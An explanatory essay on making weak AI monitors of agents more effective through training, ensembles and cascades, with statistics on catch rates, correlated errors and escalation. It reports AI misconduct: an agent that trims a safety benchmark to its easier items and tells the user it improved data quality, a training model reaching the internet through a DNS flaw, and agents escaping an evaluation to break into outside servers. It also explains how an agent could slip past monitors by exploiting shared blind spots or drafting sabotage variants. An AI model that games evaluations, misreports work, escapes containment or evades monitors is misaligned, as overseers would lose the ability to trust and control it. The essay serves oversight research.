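# Strengthening weak AI monitors by training, combining and escalating

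## What an AI monitor does and why a trusted one is usually weaker

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, and reads the results, often for many steps without a person watching. An AI monitor is a second AI system that reads the record of this work and scores how suspicious it looks. Developers use monitors because people cannot read everything agents do, and because an agent can cause harm during an ordinary task. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file the agent opens, or the agent may pursue a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate, which researchers call scheming.

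The monitors that developers trust most tend to be weaker models than the agents they watch because of how developers decide which models to trust.

### One session, from record to decision

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of what a monitor has to judge. The session is artificial, and a language model wrote all of it, including the tool outputs, but it has the form of a real record. In it, a user asks an agent to test two new language models on several benchmarks, one of which measures safety. The agent finds 58 duplicates among the safety benchmark's 1,250 entries and writes a script to remove them. Where two versions of a question have different difficulty ratings, the script keeps the easier one. The agent then runs the tests on the remaining 1,192 entries, which makes both models look better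 than they should, and tells the user that it has improved the quality of the data.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) write a session as a task x and a list of pairs (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), where each a is something the agent did with a tool and each o is what the tool returned. The monitor M receives the task and some view T′ of the list, and returns a suspicion score s = M(x, T′). In Storf and colleagues' experiments, a monitor is a language model plus a prompt. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a suspicion score, a whole number from 1 to 10. Ben-Levi and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100.

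Suppose a monitor gives the benchmark session a 7. The system alerts a person only if the score is above a threshold. Ben-Levi and colleagues set each monitor's threshold by running it on 620 harmless sessions and choosing the score that only 5% of them, or 31 sessions, exceed. This requires no examples of sabotage, which is useful when real ones are scarce, but the false alarm rate stays at 5% only if later harmless work resembles those 620 sessions. Nobody would review the benchmark session if the threshold were 8, but with a threshold of 6 it goes to a person, who can open the script, ask why it keeps the easier questions, and then dismiss the alarm, undo the work or stop the agent.

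A monitor may run before a command executes, after a task ends, or on old logs, and the timing limits what a human reviewer can still do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 case in which a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system for looking up internet names. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

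### What a monitor may read

An action-only monitor sees the agent's tool calls and usually the outputs. Other monitors also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. That text can reveal a plan, but Storf and colleagues remove it before their monitors see a session. They cite evidence that written reasoning does not always match what drives a model's decision and that some training makes it illegible, and they expect that future models may reason without writing anything readable. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has changed its architecture so that models think longer before producing each piece of the chain of thought, which may leave overseers with less to read. The reviewing model in OpenAI's own system still examines the reasoning alongside the agent's tool calls, so the monitors in action-only experiments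 have less information than this one.

A monitor can also use a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a passage. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. These activations form a table, A, with one row per token. The probe computes p(A) = σ(f(A)), where f reduces the table to one number, for instance by a weighted average over the tokens, and σ converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights in f.

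Because the watched model has already computed its activations, the probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Their probes looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, so the results do not carry over directly to sabotage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who used probes in 2016 to find out what information a model's internal states hold. Probes have since come into use as monitors. OpenAI's system, as described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, screens most activity with probes before any language model reads it.

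### Trust and capability

Capability is how well a monitor can review an agent's activity. Trust is a developer's confidence that the monitor will not help the agent deceive people. That confidence depends on what the developer can show about the model, so a capable model with no bad intentions may still be untrusted.

Good behaviour alone doesn't justify this confidence, since a scheming model would also behave well during testing. But developers can test with some confidence whether a model is able to scheme. They can ask it how an AI with hidden aims should act under observation, when that AI should stop cooperating, or how much of the code it writes a person will ever read. They can train the model on such questions to draw out what it knows, then score it on new ones. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to be keeping up a deception that requires this kind of thinking. If a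 model does well, the test doesn't show whether it is scheming. Developers who sort models this way therefore end up trusting only the weak ones.

The conflict therefore comes from the kind of evidence available, and better evidence could ease it. If researchers could establish from a model's internals that it was not scheming, a strong model could serve as a trusted monitor. The present test could also be too lenient. It assumes that a schemer has to plan silently, in one pass through the network, but a model trained to reason at length might spread the planning over many steps.

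The capability gap is the difference in ability between the agent and its monitor. It is likely to widen, because agents keep improving while trusted monitors must stay below the level at which scheming becomes feasible. Cost is also likely to widen it, since a monitor that reads everything has to be cheap. But a cheap monitor is not necessarily trustworthy. Ben-Levi and colleagues assume that their monitors are. They chose six inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, because they were markedly weaker than the agent, Claude Opus 4.6.

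Their results give some idea of how weak monitors go wrong. They sorted 1,200 misses from the six monitors, all made before the monitors had any extra help. In 621 the monitor did not notice the harmful action, and in 34 it found only parts of an attack spread over several steps. In the other 545, or 45%, it identified the harmful behaviour but misjudged it. In 273 of these it described the behaviour fully and then accepted an innocent explanation, and in 272 it recognised the attack but gave it too low a score. The attacks came from MonitoringBench, whose makers had refined them against three monitor models, so ordinary sabotage might well produce a different mix of errors.

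### Catch rate, false alarm rate and the curve between them

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold q. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful sessions that score above q. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless sessions that score above q. Lowering q raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate as q moves from the highest score to the lowest.

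The area under this curve, the AUROC, sums a monitor up in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The trouble is that most of the area lies at false alarm rates that nobody could afford. Take two invented monitors:

- Monitor A catches 60% of harmful sessions with no false alarms, and its catch rate then climbs in a straight line to 100% as the false alarm rate goes to 100%.
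- Monitor B starts at zero, climbs in a straight line to 100% at a false alarm rate of 40%, and stays there.

Both have an AUROC of 0.8. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 60% of the sabotage and B catches 2.5%.

Partial AUROC measures only the part of the curve where the false alarm rate is low enough to be practical. Storf and colleagues take the area under the curve between false alarm rates of 0 and 20% and divide it by 0.20, which gives the average catch rate over that range. A perfect monitor gets 1.0 and a monitor that guesses at random gets 0.1. Monitor A gets 0.64 and monitor B gets 0.25. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same range and scaling.

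Storf and colleagues found that scores from 1 to 10 did much better than yes-or-no verdicts at low false alarm rates. But a ten-point scale is still coarse. If one in a hundred harmless sessions gets a 10, no threshold can bring the false alarm rate below 1% unless it is set so high that the monitor never flags anything.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms decisive

Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions), so less than 1% of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the false alarms fall to about 500, and roughly one alarm in seven is real.

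| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 80 | 1 in 2,501 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 80 | 1 in 626 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 80 | 1 in 7 |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to read, reviewers would spend about 1,680 hours on the 1% monitor's alarms and about 97 hours on the 0.05% monitor's. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would add only 20 true alarms. The table is optimistic in holding the catch rate at 80% throughout, because a stricter threshold would normally lower it.

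Computer security researchers recognized this problem long ago. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that detecting intruders takes a very low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. People tend to focus on a test's low error rate and forget that what it tests for is rare. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on a detector of malicious commands, reports far more false positives than expected for this reason. It still advises against tuning them away, because missing an attack is worse than having analysts sift through the extra alarms.

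That advice works where there are enough analysts, so the acceptable false alarm rate depends on who or what reviews the alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged the probe's catch rate too low for it to work alone where false alarms affect users directly. Where an alarm only sends the case to another model, they regard false alarm rates of 20 to 40% as workable, and the probe catches much more at those rates.

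The low false alarm rates needed when harm is rare are also hard to measure. Half of Storf and colleagues' 7,500 test sessions are harmless, so a false alarm rate of 0.05% would mean fewer than two false alarms. Ben-Levi and colleagues have 620 harmless sessions, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.16%. A tester would need about 6,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%.

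### Four ways to strengthen a monitor, and the evidence for them

Developers can train a monitor, or choose its prompt, using artificial examples of sabotage. They can combine several monitors into an ensemble, which helps to the extent that the members do not all make the same mistakes. They can build a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens every session and escalates some to a more expensive monitor, an investigating agent or a person. Each escalation adds to the cost. They can also add an untrusted monitor about as capable as the agent and check whether the two collude. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) identifies collusion as a danger, particularly when the monitor and agent share the same weights. The difference in ability that remains after these measures is the effective gap.

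Mathematics can show what follows from given error rates, as in the table above, and the most that combining monitors could gain, but not that real monitors meet the assumptions behind these calculations.

Controlled experiments can measure catch rates because the experimenters know which sessions contain sabotage. Storf and colleagues gave agents a secret harmful task and ran a program afterwards to check whether they had completed it. They excluded the sessions in which the agent failed, about 49% of those with a secret task. Their catch rate therefore covers only successful sabotage by agents following instructions. An agent acting for its own reasons might sabotage differently.

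Developers' reports cover real traffic, including the volume of alarms and response times. They give much less information about harmful sessions that monitors missed, because nobody has a full count of harmful sessions and the developer chooses what to publish. Incidents and outside reviews provide examples of misconduct that no experimenter staged. There are few of them, but they can expose failures that a catch rate leaves out, especially low coverage, where coverage is the share of an agent's activity that any monitor examines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation.

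## The mathematics of combining several monitors

### Signal, systematic error and noise

Three monitors can do much better than one, or hardly better at all, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. To see why, split the suspicion score that monitor i gives session x into three parts:

sᵢ(x) = q(x) + bᵢ(x) + ε

The signal q(x) is the correct score for the session. The systematic error bᵢ(x) is the error monitor i makes every time it scores this session. The noise ε changes from run to run because language models normally generate text partly at random.

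Suppose the session with the trimmed safety benchmark deserves an 8, but one monitor tends to accept the agent's explanation about data quality and gives it a 4 on average, with one run perhaps returning a 3 and the next a 5. Averaging m runs divides the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the noise by m, so the average of a hundred runs would be very close to 4, which is still far from 8.

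A misleading explanation that fools one monitor may not fool another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It splits each grader's error into a part c shared by all graders and a part u specific to that grader. If these parts are independent, the average of J graders has an error with variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so adding graders reduces only the second term.

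### The variance of an average

The same point can be put in terms of correlation, which testers can measure. Take n monitors whose errors all have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

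Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As the number of monitors n grows, (1 − r)/n goes to zero, but the correlation r between their errors doesn't change. With r = 0.6, averaging three monitors reduces the error variance to 73% of a single monitor's, and averaging ten reduces it to 64%. It can't fall below 60%, however many monitors are added. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one monitor, where r is the systematic share of that monitor's error variance.

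This is an old result in statistics. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) proves it for forests of decision trees. The algorithm generates each tree independently, but the trees' predictions still correlate because every tree learns from the same dataset. Monitors that different companies build separately can be correlated in much the same way.

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of monitors, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For language models that judge text, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement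 Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten are equivalent to about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure describes only variance. It does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

### What correlation does to the catch rate

Variance limits how low a developer can set the threshold. Suppose harmless sessions get normally distributed scores with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1, and harmful sessions get scores with the same spread but a mean 2 higher. All other variation in the scores counts as error.

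For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The harmful mean is only 2 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so most harmful sessions score below the threshold and a single monitor catches 37% of them.

Averaging three monitors with r = 0.6 leaves both means unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to √0.733, or 0.86. The threshold can therefore fall to 1.99, almost exactly the harmful mean, and the ensemble catches 50%. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the threshold falls to 1.47. Harmful scores also cluster more tightly around their mean, which is well above that threshold, so the ensemble catches 80%.

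In general the catch rate is Φ(2/√v − 2.33), where v = r + (1 − r)/n and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Correlation r | 1 monitor | 3 monitors | 10 monitors | Unlimited monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 66% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

Three monitors with a correlation of 0.1 outperform any number of monitors with a correlation of 0.6, so a developer with money for more monitors should usually add different ones before adding more of the same. Running the same monitor repeatedly also has limited benefit. If noise makes up 20% of one monitor's error variance, running it five times raises its catch rate from 37% to 44%, and further runs can raise it to at most 46%.

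Every ensemble catches less when the limit on false alarms is stricter. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the single monitor catches 10%, three monitors with r = 0.6 catch 17%, and three with r = 0.1 catch 45%.

These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed, the monitors are equally good, and r is the same for every pair of monitors. Normality is the weakest assumption, because scores from 1 to 10 cannot follow a bell curve exactly, and the fit may be poor far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where the threshold sits. The example also uses one r for harmless and harmful sessions. In reality, the correlation on harmless sessions determines how far the threshold can drop, while the correlation on harmful sessions affects how many of them fall below it. A developer can measure the first correlation on ordinary traffic but needs examples of sabotage to measure the second.

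When monitors differ in quality, their scores should be weighted differently. Suppose a developer combines the good monitor above with a poor one, whose class means are only half a standard deviation apart. Assume their errors are independent. A plain average of the two catches 29%, which is worse than the good monitor alone. Giving the good monitor four times the weight of the poor one raises the catch rate to 40%.

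### Averaging and voting

A developer can also have each monitor flag sessions separately and then count the flags. If three independent monitors each catch 70% of harmful sessions and falsely flag 1% of harmless ones, all three miss a harmful session with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. An ensemble that needs only one flag therefore catches 97.3% of harmful sessions, but it also flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless ones. The same kind of arithmetic gives the rates for rules that require two or three flags.

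| Rule | Catch rate, same thresholds | False alarm rate, same thresholds | Catch rate with thresholds reset to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may flag | 97.3% | about 3% | 91% |
| Majority | 78.4% | about 0.03% | 97% |
| All must agree | 34.3% | 0.0001% | 94% |
| Average the scores | – | – | 99.5% |

In a service with 100 harmful sessions among a million, acting on a flag from any one monitor would catch 97 of them and raise about 29,700 false alarms. Requiring a majority of the monitors to flag a session would catch 78, with about 300 false alarms, and requiring all of them to flag it would catch 34, with about one.

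Much of the difference in the first two columns between letting any one monitor flag and requiring unanimity comes from where the thresholds happen to be. The last column shows the catch rates assuming normally distributed scores, with thresholds set so that each rule gives 1% false alarms overall. All the rules then beat the single monitor's 70%, and requiring unanimity catches more than letting any one monitor flag.

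Averaging does best because it uses more of the information in each monitor's score. A vote counts a score just over the threshold the same as an extreme one, and it ignores three scores that all fall just short. Under the assumptions of the example, no other way of combining the scores can beat the average. When those assumptions don't hold, voting has some advantages. One monitor that returns a wild score can drag an average over the threshold, but in a vote that monitor counts only once. Averaging also needs scores on a common scale, and Afrin and Shihab caution that converting each judge's scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them up.

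Flagging a conversation when any one monitor raises an alarm makes most sense when the monitors look for different things. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) pair a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe with a detector for conversations that don't resemble the training data. They flag a conversation if it seems unsafe or unlike the training data. Averaging the two scores could hide a clear warning from one monitor when the other sees no problem. However, flagging on either signal causes extra false alarms on conversations that are unusual but harmless.

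The first two columns need independence. If the three monitors always made identical decisions, every voting rule would catch 70% at 1% false alarms, exactly like one monitor. (Running monitors in sequence, so that some read only what others pass on, changes the arithmetic again.)

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The 78.4% for majority voting is an instance of a result from 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury choosing between two verdicts. Suppose each juror is right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and p is above one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury (for odd sizes) and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

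If p is below one half, larger juries do worse. For monitors, p has to be above one half on harmful sessions and, separately, on harmless ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the same condition for a courtroom, where each judge must be more likely right than wrong when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. A monitor with a strict threshold can easily fall below one half on harmful sessions. Three independent monitors that each catch 37% of sabotage catch only 31% by majority vote. The vote also cuts their false alarms from 1% to about 0.03%, which leaves room to lower the thresholds. If the developer leaves the thresholds alone, the majority vote will miss more sabotage than a single monitor would.

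Independence is harder to get, because votes can correlate through a common cause even when the monitors can't see each other's verdicts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption often fails for this reason. Monitors have such a common cause, since they all read a record that the agent largely wrote.

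One repair is to assume independence only among sessions with the same common causes, such as the same plausible excuse in the record. But then the competence assumption fails, because in some of those sessions the excuse will fool most monitors. Suppose that in five out of six harmful sessions each monitor has an 80% chance of noticing the harm, and that in the sixth the record is misleading and the chance is 20%. Each monitor still catches 70% overall. A majority of three catches 76%, slightly less than the 78% it would catch with full independence. As more monitors are added, the catch rate levels off near 83%, because a large majority catches nearly everything in the first group and nearly nothing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit as "the group cannot beat the facts." In the misleading sessions, going from one monitor to three lowers the catch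 rate from 20% to 10%.

Kohli found that the nine judges' majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the judges' votes had been independent.

### Disagreement and error

For averages of scores, there is an exact relation between how much the members disagree and how much the ensemble gains. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for neural networks, but it holds for any predictors. Let y be the correct score, s₁, …, sₙ the members' scores and s̄ their average. Then

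(s̄ − y)² = average of (sᵢ − y)² − average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. This follows from writing sᵢ − y as (sᵢ − s̄) + (s̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose a harmful session deserves 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and three monitors give it 40, 70 and 85. Their squared errors are 3,600, 900 and 225, which average 1,575. An ensemble that averages their scores gives 65, so its squared error is 1,225. The difference, 350, is the variance of the three scores, which measures how much the monitors disagree.

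Since disagreement is never negative, the error of the averaged score is never higher than the monitors' average error. It can still be higher than the best monitor's error, as it is here, where the third monitor alone has an error of 225. More disagreement does not always help, because a monitor that scores at random increases disagreement but also raises the average error. If the monitors are identical, disagreement is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

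The relation holds for squared error but not for votes. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) points out that an ensemble that classifies cases can make more errors than its average member. The majority vote that lowered the catch rate from 37% to 31% made more errors on harmful sessions than its average monitor did.

Disagreement is useful in practice because a developer can compute it without knowing which sessions are harmful. If the monitors disagree strongly about a session, their average error on it must be large, which is a good reason to look more closely. Low disagreement proves little about their error, because three monitors that all give the harmful session a 20 agree perfectly and are all badly wrong.

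Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't close this gap. If every monitor scores some kind of sabotage 30 points too low, the scores are exactly what they would be if the monitors were accurate and the sabotage were 30 points less suspicious. Telling these cases apart requires data from outside the ensemble, such as sessions whose correct labels the tester already knows.

### When the agent chooses where to attack

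These averages all cover a fixed collection of sessions, but an agent that wants to get away with sabotage can choose which kind to commit. If an ensemble catches a share c₁ of one kind, c₂ of another and so on, its catch rate in a test is the average of these shares, weighted by how common each kind is in the test. An agent that knows which kind the ensemble catches least often can commit only that kind, which lowers the catch rate to the smallest share.

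Monitors whose misses are almost uncorrelated on a test set can still share a blind spot that an agent could exploit. Suppose three monitors all miss a kind of sabotage that makes up 2% of the test sessions, and each catches 70% of the remaining sessions, independently of the other two. The correlation between any two monitors' misses is then about 0.04, so the three count as about 2.75 independent monitors. If a flag from any one monitor is enough, together they catch 95% of the test sessions, but none of the sabotage by an agent that sticks to the blind spot.

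A higher measured correlation would at least be a warning. But the average correlation between pairs can be the same whether or not a shared blind spot exists. Imagine four equally common kinds of sabotage and two possible ensembles:

| Kind of sabotage | Monitors in ensemble 1 that catch it | Monitors in ensemble 2 that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A | all three | none |
| B | only the first | the second and third |
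| C | only the second | the first and third |
| D | only the third | the first and second |

In both ensembles, each monitor catches half the sabotage, and every pair of monitors has zero correlation. If a flag from any one monitor counts as a catch, ensemble 1 catches all the sabotage and ensemble 2 catches 75%. An agent facing ensemble 2 can always choose A, the sabotage that none of its monitors catch.

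*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the combined models fail together. In Chen's data, 67 language models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a Gaussian model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and solving mathematics is a different task from spotting sabotage. The rate of joint failure matters because no vote can flag a session that every monitor passes. Averaging the monitors' scores can flag such a session if several scores are slightly raised, but not if all are low.

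The agent may not need to know the blind spot in advance if it can try several versions of its sabotage. In the worked example, three monitors with r = 0.1 caught 80% of harmful sessions. Suppose an agent could draft ten versions, with independent errors in their average scores, and carry out only the least suspicious. The ensemble would catch it only if all ten scored above the threshold, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Afrin and Shihab bound the gain from this kind of search. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected error in the score of the version chosen from K candidates is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the average's error. Adding monitors reduces v only to a floor set by their correlation.

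This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because an agent at work usually can't see its monitors' scores and a failed attempt may get it shut down. The agent has to guess what the monitors will miss. Being more capable than the monitors probably helps it guess, and having trained on much the same text would help too.

A model trained against an ensemble doesn't have to guess what will score well, because it repeatedly gets the ensemble's scores as feedback. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The ensembles made it harder for the language model to earn high scores by exploiting errors, but some exploits still worked because every member had the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems against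 several evaluators improved at first, but with longer training its share of correct answers fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

To learn how an ensemble would hold up against a capable agent, a tester therefore has to search for attacks that beat all of its monitors at once. The refined attacks in MonitoringBench partly meet this need. If a test set lacks such attacks, a low correlation between monitors shows that they miss different sessions in that set, but an agent could still look for attacks outside it that they all miss.

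## The mathematics of passing suspicious cases upward

Every monitor in an ensemble reads every session, which gets expensive when some of the monitors are large models. A cascade saves money by giving the expensive monitor only the sessions that a cheap one escalates. The designer has to decide which sessions to clear, which to escalate and which to flag.

### Flagging by likelihood ratio

With a single monitor and a fixed false alarm rate, the best rule has been known since the 1930s. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that no rule catches more than one based on the likelihood ratio:

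Λ(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

The numerator is the probability that a harmful session produces the record x, and the denominator is the same probability for a harmless session. The rule flags every session whose ratio is above a cutoff, and the permitted false alarm rate determines the cutoff. Here is an example with invented figures:

| What the agent did | Share of harmless sessions | Share of harmful sessions | Likelihood ratio |
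|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off logging | 0.2% | 12% | 60 |
| Sent data to a new address | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Installed an unknown package | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| None of these | 98% | 39% | 0.4 |

Suppose the developer can tolerate a false alarm rate of 1%. Flagging unknown packages, the most common of the three warning signs, catches 25% of the sabotage at that rate. The likelihood ratio rule instead flags the first two rows, which also account for 1% of harmless sessions but contain 36% of the sabotage. The proof of the lemma uses the same comparison. Replacing flagged sessions with unflagged ones that are equally common in harmless traffic would trade higher likelihood ratios for lower ones, so it can't catch more sabotage.

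Any score that ranks sessions in the same order as Λ leads to the same flags, so a monitor doesn't have to compute Λ itself. The probability that a session is harmful is one such score. If 100 sessions in a million are harmful, a session with a Λ of 60 has only about a 0.6% probability of being harmful, and Λ must be about 10,000 for that probability to reach 50%.

Putting cases in the right order still requires some estimate of both probabilities. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of data for the denominator, but estimating the numerator requires examples of sabotage. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) say in *StepShield* that real cases of agents going rogue are too rare for statistical evaluation, so they had language models write sessions based on 127 incident patterns.

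Suppose an action appears in one harmless session in 10,000 and in none of a developer's 200 examples of sabotage. With 95% confidence, it appears in between zero and about 1.5% of all sabotage sessions, so its likelihood ratio is between 0 and about 150. The developer can't tell whether the action belongs at the bottom of the ranking or near the top. Even the 0 to 150 range assumes that real sabotage resembles the examples.

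The lemma also assumes that the numerator is fixed. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* compares two "simple" hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every possible record. An agent that changes its method of sabotage changes the numerator, so a ranking that was right for past attacks can be wrong for the next one.

A monitor can do without the numerator by flagging whatever is improbable in normal use. Feng and colleagues did roughly this when they added detectors for unfamiliar conversations to their safety classifier. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier alone caught an average of 38.8% of alignment failures, and adding either of two such detectors raised the average to 43.1%.

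### When to ask for a second opinion

A monitor that can only flag or clear sessions has to guess about those it can't judge. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. As stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from the system's best guess exceeds the loss from declining.

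For a monitor, let p be the probability that a session is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of escalating. Clearing the session has an expected loss of pM, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Escalating is best when both are greater than d, which means

d/M < p < 1 − d/F

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an escalation and a false alarm is 50 times as bad, the cheap monitor should escalate every session with a probability of harm between 0.1% and 98%. When one session in 10,000 is harmful, these limits correspond to likelihood ratios of about 10 and 490,000, so the cheap monitor will hardly ever have strong enough evidence to flag a session by itself.

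This calculation assumes the second opinion is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Under its optimal rule, a case goes to the second model when that model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of escalation. If the second model is always right, this reduces to Chow's rule.

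An escalation rule that considers only the small model's confidence can work poorly when the larger model is good at only some cases. In one experiment, a small image classifier could pass pictures to a larger one that had trained mainly on dogs. Escalating the pictures the small model was least sure of did worse than a rule that also considered the larger model's confidence, because it could send the dog specialist pictures of other things. A monitor that specialises in reviewing code could cause the same problem in a cascade that also handles email.

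A real cascade has to decide whether to run the expensive model before seeing its output. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the cheap model's output, where escalation would help. In the dog experiment, this worked better than relying on the cheap model's confidence alone, although in one version of the experiment the network fitted its training data too closely to generalise. A monitor developer would need labelled examples of sabotage to train such a network.

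### A cascade for rare targets

When targets are rare, most of the reduction in computation comes from discarding obvious negatives early. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector built on this principle. The detector checks small windows all over an image, and nearly all of them contain no face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, or about one in 148,000.

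Viola and Jones's cascade has 38 stages. The first checks only whether the region of the eyes is darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, which takes about 60 processor instructions. They set its threshold so low that it passed every face in their validation data, along with 40% of the windows without a face. Each later stage is slightly more complex and processes only the windows that every earlier stage passed, so a rejection at any stage is final. The full detector contains over 6,000 features, but it evaluated an average of only 10 per window on the test set.

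The later stages have the harder job, because the windows that reach them look most like faces. Misses also accumulate, so if each of the 38 stages caught 99% of the faces that reached it, the whole cascade would catch only 68%. Viola and Jones call the early filter's rate of misses "the key measure" of this approach. They point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that learning algorithms don't usually aim for extremely high detection rates. The designer therefore has to lower the threshold deliberately.

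Faces don't change their appearance to get past the first stage. An agent that can guess how the cheap monitor works might.

### Cost and catch rate

Suppose the cheap monitor costs c₁ per session, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one escalates a share e of sessions. Every session costs c₁, and the escalated share also costs c₂, so the average cost per session is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a formula for any number of stages, which multiplies each stage's cost by the share of cases that reach it.

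A harmful session leads to an alarm only if both monitors flag it. If the cheap monitor catches a share t₁ of harmful sessions and the expensive one catches a share t₂ of those that reach it, the cascade catches a share t₁ × t₂. The false alarm rates f₁ and f₂ multiply in the same way.

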